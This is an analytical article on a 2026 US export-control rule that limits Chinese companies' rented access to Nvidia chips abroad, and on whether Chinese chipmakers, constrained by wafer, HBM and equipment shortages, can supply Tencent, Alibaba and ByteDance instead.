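Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use the computing. BIS chose these countries because they have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips shipped there might end up with buyers who are not allowed to have them. The requirement also applies to transfers within each country, so a Malaysian operator selling its used H100s to another Malaysian operator may need a licence. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

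This provision does not depend on the 12 million TPP threshold. A Thai university that wants a few dozen Nvidia chips for its own research could need a licence even if it has no Chinese customers. The exception for recommendation systems does not apply here, because BIS attached it to the data-centre provision.

Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, as are foreign companies whose ultimate parent is American. The exemption requires monthly reporting, according to Stan. It favours American cloud companies over their local competitors in places like Johor, because Microsoft, unlike a Malaysian company, can import chips without waiting for a licence.

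American companies covered by the exemption still face limits on renting the chips to Chinese customers. Oracle needs no licence under the country provision to ship Nvidia chips to its own data centre in Malaysia. But if it plans to give Tencent more than 12 million TPP there, the supplier needs a licence under the data-centre provision. A Malaysian operator with the same plan would face both requirements.

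BIS also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The rule would have divided countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips in most of them, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. With the rule withdrawn, suppliers do not need a country-based licence to send chips to most US allies, but they still have to check whether a data centre in a country such as Japan will serve Chinese companies.

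Chinese customers might try to move to countries with weaker oversight. BIS warned that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It said the consequences could include import restrictions, stricter licensing and a lower status in the US export control system. Companies and individuals who take part in evasion could go on the Entity List, which would cut them off from many American products.

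### Chips that foreign foundries make for Chinese designers

The November rule also affects chips that Chinese companies design for themselves. TSMC and Samsung use American technology in their factories, so the United States can control some of the chips they make, even chips with no American parts.

A foundry cannot always tell what a customer will do with an advanced chip, so in January 2025 BIS introduced a rule that foundries and packaging companies must presume certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips for data centres unless they can show otherwise. If they cannot, they need a licence for shipments that the restrictions cover.

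Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) described three ways to overcome the presumption in a rule it published in April. The designer can be on BIS's list of approved companies, the packaging company can be on a similar list, or the designer can qualify as "authorized" by meeting criteria in the regulations. A company has to apply to a committee of US officials to get onto either list.

The November rule leaves fewer of these options for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and the options they lose depend on where they or their ultimate parents are based. A Chinese company would gain little by moving a design office to Singapore, because the office's parent would still be Chinese and Singapore now has its own licence requirement.

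If a Chinese company designs an ordinary server processor and orders it from a foreign foundry, the foundry has to treat it as an AI chip unless it has a permitted way to prove that it isn't one. Without one, the foundry can apply for a licence or turn down the order. This could matter to ByteDance, which is designing a server CPU as well as AI chips, if it planned to use a foreign foundry.

BIS said the change would give the US government "critical oversight" of companies that try to use advanced factories in third countries. TSMC and Samsung have since suspended some orders. The rule, which makes Nvidia computing harder for Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance to rent, may therefore also limit their supply of alternatives.

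### When the requirements apply

The rule came into force on 19 November 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with significant computing have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. New supplies of chips for such services have needed a licence since 19 November, apart from some shipments already on their way, which had a further 30 days. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) wrongly said the rule itself would take effect in 90 days.

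Existing operators have to obtain a licence within the 90 days, and applying for one is not enough. BIS could therefore end some services by taking too long to decide. BIS says operators that carry on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". Data centres need a steady supply of new chips, so losing access could cost an operator much more than its Chinese customers bring in.

Operators also have to consider their past business. Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. Many in the industry had thought these services were lawful, and Wiley Rein's account of the 2009 opinion supports that view. Operators that apply for a licence have to tell BIS about this past business, so some may prefer to end their Chinese contracts quietly.

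The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. BIS could then change details such as the threshold or how it adds up linked data centres, but it does not have to. The three companies are therefore setting their 2027 budgets before they know the final terms of the rule or which of their existing services will get licences.

### The first effects on rented computing

Nvidia has set its own limits on the business that its cloud customers do with Chinese companies. It has good reason to, because it could be liable for supplying chips to a data centre that it knew would serve Chinese companies without a licence. A BIS licence does not remove Nvidia's limits. Even with one, a cloud company still needs Nvidia to sell it the chips, and may not want to risk that supply for a Chinese customer.

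Some contracts have already fallen through. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, lost a contract for rented computing. Moonshot is much smaller than Tencent, Alibaba or ByteDance and has fewer alternatives. It has neither a chip unit like Alibaba's T-Head nor profits like ByteDance's to pay for a change of suppliers.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, counted $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business. This is almost three times the roughly $4.5 billion that Tencent reportedly planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2027, but the two figures are not directly comparable because large computing contracts often run for several years. If these contracts averaged four years, the total would be about $3.1 billion a year.

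The count also combines cancelled business with delayed business, and some of the delayed business may go ahead if BIS grants licences. Cancelling a rental contract doesn't immediately free its full value for Chinese chips, because rent is paid over the life of the contract. A company buying chips pays for them mostly up front and also needs a data centre to put them in. If Tencent cancelled a four-year lease worth $1 billion a year, it would save $1 billion in 2027, but buying chips to replace all of that computing could cost much more than $1 billion that year.

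## Three views of what the shift means

Executives, officials and analysts disagree about what will happen if Chinese companies move spending from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers. Some think the companies are being forced to use worse chips, which will slow Chinese AI. Others expect the orders to build up China's chip industry until the country no longer needs Nvidia. The shift could also be a hedge by companies that still prefer Nvidia chips and are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the November rule. These views overlap, and Tencent's president expressed two of them on one investor call.

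### A step down that slows Chinese AI

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule on 18 November, "It sets everyone back in China." In remarks that ABC News reported, he explained that everyone now has less advanced computing to work with, no matter when they began leasing or building capacity abroad. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that he expected the next version of Hunyuan, Tencent's family of AI models, to take longer to train. Lau was speaking to shareholders and had good reason to play the problem down, so his admission is fairly strong evidence of a setback.

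A training run needs a certain amount of computation, so a company with fewer chips has to run them for longer. If a model takes 30 million chip-hours, 20,000 chips can finish it in about two months, while 10,000 need about four. Slower chips also lengthen the run. The company can keep to its schedule by training a smaller model, but that model will probably be less capable.

James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told the Associated Press that Chinese AI companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's most advanced chips. ByteDance is an example. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that found ByteDance was the main tenant for about $2.5 billion of hardware at Aolani, a Malaysian cloud company. ByteDance also reportedly accounted for nearly 70% of the business of DayOne, a data-centre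 operator.

Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to a Reuters story published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a start-up's worst-case forecast. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have more chips in China, so they would probably lose less time.

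Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. Its delay is weaker evidence about the rule, which took effect only on 19 November, too late to explain much of a delay to a model due that month. One of Reuters's sources blamed the delay partly on safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic had built against distillation, which means training a model on a more capable one's answers. The same source expected the rule to cause more delay, perhaps into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 2 December, Reuters went further than its original story and cited Z.AI as a start-up that the restrictions were already disrupting.

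The limits on distillation will also make the chip rule's effect harder to measure, because if Chinese models fall behind in 2027, the rule may be only part of the reason. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a CNBC report that the performance gap between leading Chinese and American models could widen through 2027 because of both the rule and the limits on distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also cites both causes.

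Many American supporters of the rule want this slowdown. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, said in December 2023, "We cannot let China get these chips, period." Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips* that chip sales, smuggling and remote access greatly weakened the American position. He adds that competition from China pushed American AI companies to move faster and made sensible AI policy harder. By his reasoning, a larger American lead would also make careful AI development easier.

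Support for tighter controls crosses party lines. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused either Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, or the system he sold into of harming national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Some evidence suggests the slowdown will be small. James Mitchell of Tencent saw no impact on its cloud business, which mostly runs inference. He said inference could now run on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Developers are also reducing the amount of computing their models need. In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion.

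Running existing models cheaply does not produce new ones, however, and Lau expected the delay to come in training. American companies can also copy efficient designs, since Chinese developers publish much of their research. If a new method halves the computing a model needs, a company with ten times as many chips benefits too. Efficiency can therefore keep Chinese models improving without closing the gap with American ones.

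### Orders that build a Chinese chip industry

Lau also predicted that US controls would "speed up" the development of China's chip industry, because all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic suppliers. Eddie Wu of Alibaba was more confident, telling investors the next day that Alibaba's progress with domestic computing was ahead of its expectations.

Alibaba is already using T-Head's chips to train its next Qwen model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). Ganglani quotes Wu as saying that T-Head's current chips can fully support training "ultra-large-scale" models, but Yicai Global reports that he expected this by the first quarter of 2027. Either way, he thinks Alibaba will soon be able to train its largest models without Nvidia.

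T-Head plans to finish launching its M890 chip in 2026 and to start mass production of the J900 and V900 in 2027, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). Wu said Alibaba would have more control over how quickly it improved its models once production expanded in 2027 and 2028. A change in US policy could no longer interrupt its work so easily. But Alibaba is preparing to sell shares in T-Head, so Wu has a financial reason to sound optimistic.

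Large orders help a chip designer because developing a chip costs about the same however many it sells. Suppose development costs 5 billion yuan. If the designer sells 50,000 chips, it has to recover 100,000 yuan on each, but if it sells 500,000, it has to recover only 10,000. It can then lower its price, or keep the price and spend the extra profit on the next chip.

Huawei's sales suggest how quickly this revenue can grow. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* puts its AI chip revenue at $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 and $4.73 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. That is almost a 14-fold increase, or about 34% a quarter on average. Nvidia took longer to grow as much from the same starting point, according to Futurum Group. But Huawei also benefited from a worldwide AI boom and from Beijing pushing Chinese companies to buy its chips, so US controls explain only part of the growth.

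Large customers also improve a supplier's software. Every accelerator needs software to turn a developer's program into instructions for the chip, and many faults appear only when thousands of chips work together for weeks. One chip may stall while waiting for data from another, or a common operation may run far more slowly than it should. A company like ByteDance can find such faults and has engineers who can help fix them, which improves the software for the supplier's other customers too.

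Nvidia works directly with Chinese AI developers to get more out of its chips, according to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026). The paper also argues that Nvidia's products would be noticeably worse to use without the engineers it employs in China. Until November, Chinese companies did much of their hardest training on rented Nvidia chips, so Chinese suppliers missed the work most likely to expose faults in their own chips. If that training moves to Huawei or T-Head, those suppliers will get the help from developers that Nvidia used to get.

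Nvidia could find it hard to win these customers back. Companies that switch to Chinese chips have to adapt their code and retrain their engineers, and would have to do so again to return. Nvidia reported $12.4 billion of revenue from China in the six months to July 2026, about 7% of its total, according to Parekh. That figure excludes Nvidia's sales to companies elsewhere that rent the chips to Chinese customers. Culper Research, which bets against Nvidia's shares, estimates that Chinese demand accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the previous financial year.

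However, more orders may not lead to more chips. If Chinese producers already can't keep up with demand, as Reuters's sources said, extra orders may only lengthen waits and raise prices. Chinese chips may also improve without catching up to Nvidia's, which are improving too. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology and national security at the White House under Biden, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. He thinks the AI chip industry differs from others in which China has replaced foreign suppliers.

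Those who expect the industry to grow can reply that high prices and long queues encourage investment. A manufacturer may hesitate to build a factory if Washington could let Nvidia back into the market before it opens. The rule makes that less likely, so factories are a safer investment. Also, if Chinese companies can't get Nvidia's best chips, Huawei can take Nvidia's place in China with chips that are good enough for those companies, even if they don't match Nvidia's.

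### Whether export controls backfire

This is part of an older dispute about whether export controls strengthen the industry that Washington wants to hold back. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that concluded they had. Huang similarly argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market and that licensed sales preserve American influence, according to *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026).

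Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, but others make it too. Patel and colleagues published a defence of remote access four days before BIS released the rule. They wrote that when Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips abroad, American companies earned the profits, and the US government could monitor the developers and cut them off almost instantly. Renting also gave Chinese companies less reason to use domestic chips, though Patel and colleagues suggest that this effect may have been slight. They support some restrictions on China but object to this kind.

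Supporters of controls answer that Beijing would try to replace Nvidia in any case, since it was steering companies toward Chinese chips well before the November rule. They argue that selling China Nvidia chips would give it more computing in the meantime and delay its own chip industry very little.

A remark Huang made in April 2026 helps their case. He said that Chinese manufacturers were good at their work and would "continue to advance from 7nm and beyond", 7nm being the process node that had been their limit. If they will advance whatever Washington does, controls can't be the main cause of their progress. Huang could answer that controls still speed it up by giving Chinese suppliers orders from companies that would rather have bought from Nvidia. The November rule could move such orders, because Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies that kept using Nvidia despite pressure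 from Beijing.

Chip sales to China can also reduce the computing power available to the United States. IFP, which favours tighter limits, estimates that each H200 made for export uses capacity that could have made newer B200 chips with 1.7 times the processing performance. This matters most when factories are full, because with spare capacity Nvidia could make both.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wants the United States to withhold both powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Equipment matters here because new orders can build up China's chip industry only if its factories can expand. Strict controls on chips combined with loose controls on equipment would be most likely to backfire. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei also has a commercial interest in slowing them down.

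Chinese reactions to the rule have been mixed. Analysts Tao quotes in the state-run Global Times accept that tighter controls could partly limit access to advanced computing, but think demand for affordable AI services could speed up the move to domestic chips. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule. The threat may be only weak evidence that Beijing doesn't see the rule as good for China on balance, because it came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, when both governments wanted something to bargain with.

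People also disagree about how much a few years matter. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, as central to the debate about controls. If AI soon starts to improve itself rapidly, a lead of one or two years could be decisive, and might be worth giving up the Chinese chip market for. If progress is more gradual, a strong Chinese chip industry in the 2030s could harm the United States more than the delay helped it. People who agree on the facts about Huawei's factories could therefore still disagree about whether the rule was wise.

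### A hedge by companies that still prefer Nvidia

Reuters reports that the companies are waiting to see how Washington enforces the rule, and that Tencent would move most of its Nvidia budget only if it lost all access to Nvidia chips. This suggests that Tencent prefers Nvidia's chips. If it thought Chinese chips were better value, it could move most of the money whatever Washington did.

Chinese customers also rushed to buy Nvidia chips when they could. According to IFP, they had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, when Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 in stock. Those orders are almost a year old, and Chinese chips have improved since. Some buyers may also have over-ordered because they expected a shortage. Even so, orders for nearly three times the available stock suggest a strong preference for Nvidia.

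US policy has also changed often enough to make it sensible to wait before switching completely. A company that moved its whole Nvidia budget to Chinese chips in May 2025, just after Washington blocked H20 sales, might have regretted it in July, when Washington cleared the way for those sales to resume. By moving part of its budget now, Tencent can secure some Chinese chips and keep money available for Nvidia's.

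Some analysts expect Washington to remain inconsistent. In the Rhodium Group note, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds consider a US policy that trades concessions with Beijing and one that strictly enforces the controls, but they think a middle path is more likely. Parekh says two American administrations chose to allow remote access, and he has long expected the US and China to find ways to keep trading technology. If Washington takes a middle path, it might license some of the computing that Chinese companies want to rent, and a company that had kept some of its Nvidia budget could then rent it.

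Nanos and colleagues doubt that the old arrangements will return. They cite reports that Dell and Supermicro have told customers in Southeast Asia that they can't ship servers already on order, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Politicians are also talking about tighter controls. Tao reports that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, expects bipartisan support for chip legislation in the next Congress.

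Waiting is also risky because if Chinese suppliers can't fill all their orders, a company that orders late may get no chips from them in 2027. For example, Tencent could hold back half of its Nvidia budget, fail to get a licensed supplier abroad, and then find that other companies had already bought the Chinese chips.

But a company can respond to both dangers without giving up on Nvidia. It can order enough Chinese chips now to keep its place in the queue and decide about the rest later. Investing in a domestic supplier, as Tencent has done with Enflame, may also make it easier to get chips in a shortage. A company can even design its own chips and keep buying Nvidia's. Google has designed AI chips for more than a decade and still buys Nvidia's for its cloud customers.

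Hedging describes Tencent's plans better than Alibaba's. Wu expects T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips, which would leave little room for a return to Nvidia. It is less clear whether ByteDance is hedging, because it had begun giving Chinese chips a larger share of its budget before the rule but also relied heavily on rented Nvidia computing in Malaysia.

### How the views fit together and where they part

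The shift could slow Chinese AI in 2027 and still strengthen the Chinese chip industry in later years. Wu expects a similar pattern at Alibaba. He told investors that the rule would affect the next year's products and services, and suggested that growth in cloud revenue could slow from 53% to between 30% and 45% before returning to 50% or more in 2028. Quarterly cloud revenue is about 61 billion yuan, so a year of 53% growth would raise it by 32 billion, and a year of 30% growth would raise it by 18 billion.

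Whether Chinese companies catch up depends on how much Nvidia computing they would otherwise have had. Suppose a company loses 40 units of rented computing, and its Chinese suppliers can deliver 10 extra units in 2027, another 20 in 2028 and another 40 in 2029. The company would be 30 units short in 2027 and 10 short in 2028, but by 2029 its 70 extra units would put it 30 ahead.

But if the company had planned to rent 40 more units every year, it would have had 120 by 2029, and its 70 units of Chinese computing would leave it 50 short. This second case is closer to IFP's projection before the rule that the computing China rented abroad would nearly triple in 2027. China could therefore build a much larger chip industry and still have less computing than it would have had with Nvidia.

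The three views lead to different expectations about supply, performance and spending.

| Question | Step down | Growing Chinese industry | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Chinese suppliers make enough chips? | No, the shortage lasts and total computing falls below plan | Increasingly, as orders pay for more capacity | Enough to replace part of the Nvidia computing |
| Can the chips do the work? | Mostly inference, with slower training of the largest models | Yes, as large users help to improve chips and software | Well enough as a backup, but companies still prefer Nvidia |
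| How much spending moves? | As much as the rule forces, and some goes unspent | Most of it, and it stays with Chinese suppliers | Part of it, and some returns if Washington grants licences |

If Chinese suppliers can't make more chips, the companies can't shift much more spending to them in 2027, however good the chips are. If the chips are plentiful but poor at training, the companies may buy them for inference and keep looking for Nvidia computing to train their largest models.

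## Can Chinese suppliers make enough chips?

Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips, can't meet the demand it already has. According to Huxiu, its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in autumn 2026 that production of its Ascend chips fell far short of what Chinese customers wanted, and urged Huawei's suppliers to work faster and make more. Any spending that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance move from Nvidia in 2027 will add to demand in a market that is short of chips.

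To make accelerators, a foundry prints the circuits of many processors on a silicon wafer. The foundry or a packaging company cuts the wafer into pieces, called dies, and tests which ones work. A packaging company then joins the working dies to HBM. The scarcest input limits how many accelerators can be made, so if China had enough working dies for a million accelerators but enough HBM for only 400,000, it could make only 400,000.

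### Wafers and the machines that print them

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that can make 7-nanometre-class chips, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). In July, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) counted 15 AI chip designers competing for this capacity. Phone processors need it too. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said in September that China could not make enough advanced chips to meet demand.

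Chinese foundries have allotted almost all of their advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and output from new lines will not grow much until the second half, according to Lin Meibing, an analyst at the research firm ICTIME quoted in the Economic Observer's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026). SMIC's own figures are a less useful guide to 2027. The company does not publish its 7 nm capacity and has said that it does not make GPUs or other main AI processors. It reports that its factories overall ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and 97.3% in the third, but those figures mostly reflect older technology.

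Goldman Sachs estimated in August that China's supply of advanced wafers would fall 92% short of demand in 2025. 王 (2026), in *DeepSeek为什么要16000张卡？*, reports that the bank expected the shortfall to narrow to 34% by 2035, with supply growing 46% a year and demand 17%. If both grew at those average rates from 2025, the shortfall would still be about 91% in 2026 and 89% in 2027. Supply in 2027 would be equivalent to roughly 20,000 wafers a month, against demand for about 176,000. These figures cover all advanced chips, including those that Chinese phone companies get from abroad, so they overstate the shortage of accelerators alone. Even so, they suggest that one more year of growth will not end the shortage.

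SMIC cannot expand quickly because it has trouble getting the machines that use light and patterned masks to print circuits. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let it ship one to China. SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of 193 nanometres. To print 7 nm circuits with DUV, it has to expose the same layer several times through different masks, so each machine processes fewer wafers, and a slight misalignment between exposures can ruin a die. Yu acknowledged that China still relies on DUV and is developing its own EUV machines.

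The United States added SMIC to its Entity List in December 2020. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to supply equipment to Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, and Americans have needed one to help run those factories. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023, and the Dutch controls cover ASML's more advanced DUV lithography machines. SMIC can keep using the machines it has, but it struggles to buy more and to replace American tools for other steps, such as etching and measuring the circuits.

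Even equipment that SMIC is free to buy arrives slowly, because chipmakers around the world are expanding at the same time. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that popular machines took 16 to 24 months to arrive and scarce ones longer. SMIC's capital expenditure fell to $1.09 billion in the third quarter because some deliveries were delayed. At those lead times, a machine ordered in December 2026 would arrive in April 2028 at the earliest. The orders that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are now considering may lead SMIC to build more, but they cannot add much capacity in 2027.

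### How many of the dies work

Goldman Sachs assumed that SMIC's yield (the share of dies that work) on advanced chips would rise from 23% in 2026 to 50% in 2030. TSMC gets more than 90% from its 7 nm process, which it has run since 2018, according to 王.

A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has room for about 90 dies of 600 square millimetres, a typical size for a large AI processor. At a yield of 23%, about 21 of them work. Some accelerators join two dies in one package, so the wafer would supply only ten of those. If the yield rose steadily toward Goldman's figure for 2030, it would be about 30% in 2027. The same wafer would then give 27 working dies, so SMIC could make nearly 30% more processors without new machines.

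A person in the AI chip supply chain gave the Economic Observer a more favourable account, saying that yields on small advanced chips were close to ideal and that the difficulty lay with large ones. A single speck of dust can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to be hit by one. His account is compatible with Goldman's 23% only if the bank's figure mainly reflects large processors. Designers can also switch off the faulty parts of some imperfect dies and sell the chips as weaker models. This lets them ship more accelerators than a strict yield figure implies, though the weaker models have less computing power.

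### High-bandwidth memory and packaging

Lin considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the tightest limit on production, ahead of advanced wafers. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the US company Micron dominate the HBM market, and Washington has restricted sales of advanced HBM to China since December 2024. Chinese chip designers increasingly buy it on the grey market, typically at several times the price abroad, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

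The main domestic hope is CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the memory chips stacked to make HBM. But in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese memory maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Any forecast of CXMT's output for 2027 therefore depends on how quickly it can learn to make HBM at scale.

Huawei says it developed the HBM in its Ascend 950 chips itself, but it has not said who manufactures it. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a report by The Information that Huawei told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some customers to find the memory themselves. The Information relied on smugglers, customers and other people who know Huawei's supply chain, and it could not tell how much memory was reaching China illegally. Still, the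 request suggests that Huawei does not have plenty of its own memory.

A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Huawei's 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory, as much as six common HBM3E stacks. At the broker's price, six stacks would cost $24,000, or about 160,000 yuan. This is nearly two-thirds of what Huawei charges for the whole card, so Huawei probably gets most of its memory for less. A smaller chip designer without its own source of memory could struggle to make a profit.

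Foreign supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is unlikely to improve much in 2027. Lin says Nvidia and foreign cloud companies have booked nearly all of next year's HBM3E, and that supplies of the older HBM3 will shrink. Cambricon's next flagship, the 690, combines two dies with 196 gigabytes of HBM3, according to a broker's note cited in Guancha's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026). Each card will therefore need large amounts of both scarce inputs, dies and memory.

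Advanced packaging is a smaller problem. China already has a large packaging industry, which can expand faster than SMIC can add 7 nm lines. JCET, one of the biggest packaging companies, raised its 2026 investment plan from 11 billion to 18.2 billion yuan, mainly for advanced packaging. Listed Chinese packaging and testing companies had combined revenue of 32.7 billion yuan in the third quarter, 28% more than a year earlier. But more packaging capacity cannot make up for a shortage of dies or memory.

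### The orders that TSMC and Samsung suspended

Before 19 November 2026, Chinese designers that could not get enough capacity at SMIC could order chips at 16 nanometres and below from TSMC or Samsung without an individual US licence. The foundry, or a packaging company approved by BIS, had to confirm that the chip had no more than 30 billion transistors. A designer could also ask BIS in advance to classify a chip as outside the controls.

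A limit of 30 billion transistors is low for an AI accelerator. Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion and its H100 has 80 billion. The check therefore let through phone processors, car and networking chips, and perhaps modest inference accelerators, but not a chip comparable to an H100.

The November rule removed the transistor check for Chinese designers, so foundries must now presume that those designers' advanced chips fall under the controls. Two people told Reuters that TSMC had ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometres (nm) and below unless the customer got a licence. TSMC would generally offer these customers only its 28 nm and 40 nm processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Most leading AI chips use 7 nm or smaller processes, so a designer that accepted TSMC's conditions would give up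 the advanced process, HBM and advanced packaging that make an accelerator competitive.

TSMC also told its staff to look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. The checks cover orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in places such as Taiwan, Japan, Europe and the United States. TSMC said publicly that it would comply with the rule, but did not comment on market rumours.

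Samsung reportedly told some Chinese customers that it would pause supplies of chips awaiting review. The Economic Observer's supply-chain source said that Samsung was somewhat less strict than TSMC, and that some Chinese designers were still trying to get a share of Samsung's limited capacity.

Even with a licence, a Chinese chip designer may not be able to return to TSMC. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that demand for advanced chips far exceeded what the company could make, and that it would not let customers sublet or auction their capacity. TSMC can therefore easily fill any capacity that Chinese designers leave. Chinese customers provided 5% of its revenue in the third quarter, down from 8% a year earlier, while North American customers provided 79%.

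Nobody has published a figure for how many AI accelerators China will lose. One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7 nm process before 19 November, but Reuters could not verify how they did so. The direct loss of powerful accelerators will probably be small because of the transistor limit, unless designers had found a way around it.

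The indirect loss could be larger, because companies that design phone and car chips may now compete for capacity at SMIC. Switching foundries often takes months, because each foundry has its own design rules. Engineers have to rework the layout, order new masks, wait for a trial batch and get customers to approve the result. BIS could reduce the competition for SMIC's capacity by granting licences. A product director at a Shenzhen chip company told the Economic Observer that ordinary consumer and car chips would very probably get them, but that nobody could predict when.

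### Which designers depended on foreign foundries

Designers rarely say who makes their chips, partly because saying so could attract American attention. The table gives the available evidence for the companies that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are likely to use.

| Designer | Evidence about its foundry | Direct exposure to the November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | The United States cut it off from TSMC in 2020, and it now relies on Chinese foundries | Low |
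| T-Head (Alibaba) | A supply-chain source sets it apart from designers that depend partly on foreign capacity | Probably low |
| Cambricon | It has been on the US Entity List since December 2022, which closed TSMC to it | Probably low |
| Enflame | It says production is normal, without naming a foundry | Uncertain |
| ByteDance | It has not announced who makes its SeedChip | Uncertain |

Huawei did get some TSMC dies after 2020 through another Chinese company, but TSMC stopped supplying that company in 2024. The evidence that T-Head does not rely on TSMC is indirect. The supply-chain source told the Economic Observer that Huawei would deliver the most Chinese AI chips in 2027 and T-Head the second most. He said the other suppliers' deliveries would depend on what they had secured in China and abroad, which implies that Huawei and T-Head do not need foreign supply. Eddie Wu's confidence that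 T-Head can supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new chips would also be hard to explain if TSMC made T-Head's chips.

Enflame's shares fell 20% on the day the rule took effect, which suggests investors thought the rule would hurt it. But they may have been selling chip designers in general. MetaX, another designer, fell almost 15% that day, even though the same source said it had nearly finished moving its C600 chips to an all-Chinese supply chain. If Enflame did depend on TSMC or Samsung, Tencent would have trouble carrying out its reported plan to spend more with Enflame in 2027.

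ByteDance could be affected through its suppliers as well as its own chips. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 GPUs. Iluvatar, too, has said its operations are normal, but its shares fell 18.5% on 25 November. If foreign foundries made those GPUs, ByteDance would have to find replacements when almost nobody has spare capacity.

### How many accelerators Huawei can make

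Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, according to 中财网's *DeepSeek生产级推理落地 昇腾出货翻倍带动产业链上行* (2026). At that pace, it would ship about 1.14 million in the full year.

The doubling may overstate current growth. Chinese suppliers shipped 1.65 million accelerators in 2025, and Huawei accounted for about half, or roughly 825,000. If Huawei shipped 286,000 in the first half of that year, it shipped about 540,000 in the second. Its shipments in the first half of 2026 were then only about 6% higher than in the previous six months. The figures may come from different counts, but they are consistent with Huawei growing fast in 2025 and then running short of parts.

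Huawei's production plan for 2026 was about 1.6 million dies, according to 数据交易网's *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为芯片 推动国产AI算力部署* (2026). This would be enough for about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators, which use two dies each, and some other models. If all 572,000 accelerators in the first half had used two dies, they would have taken more than 70% of the dies planned for the year. More likely, many were simpler models with one die, or Huawei had dies in stock.

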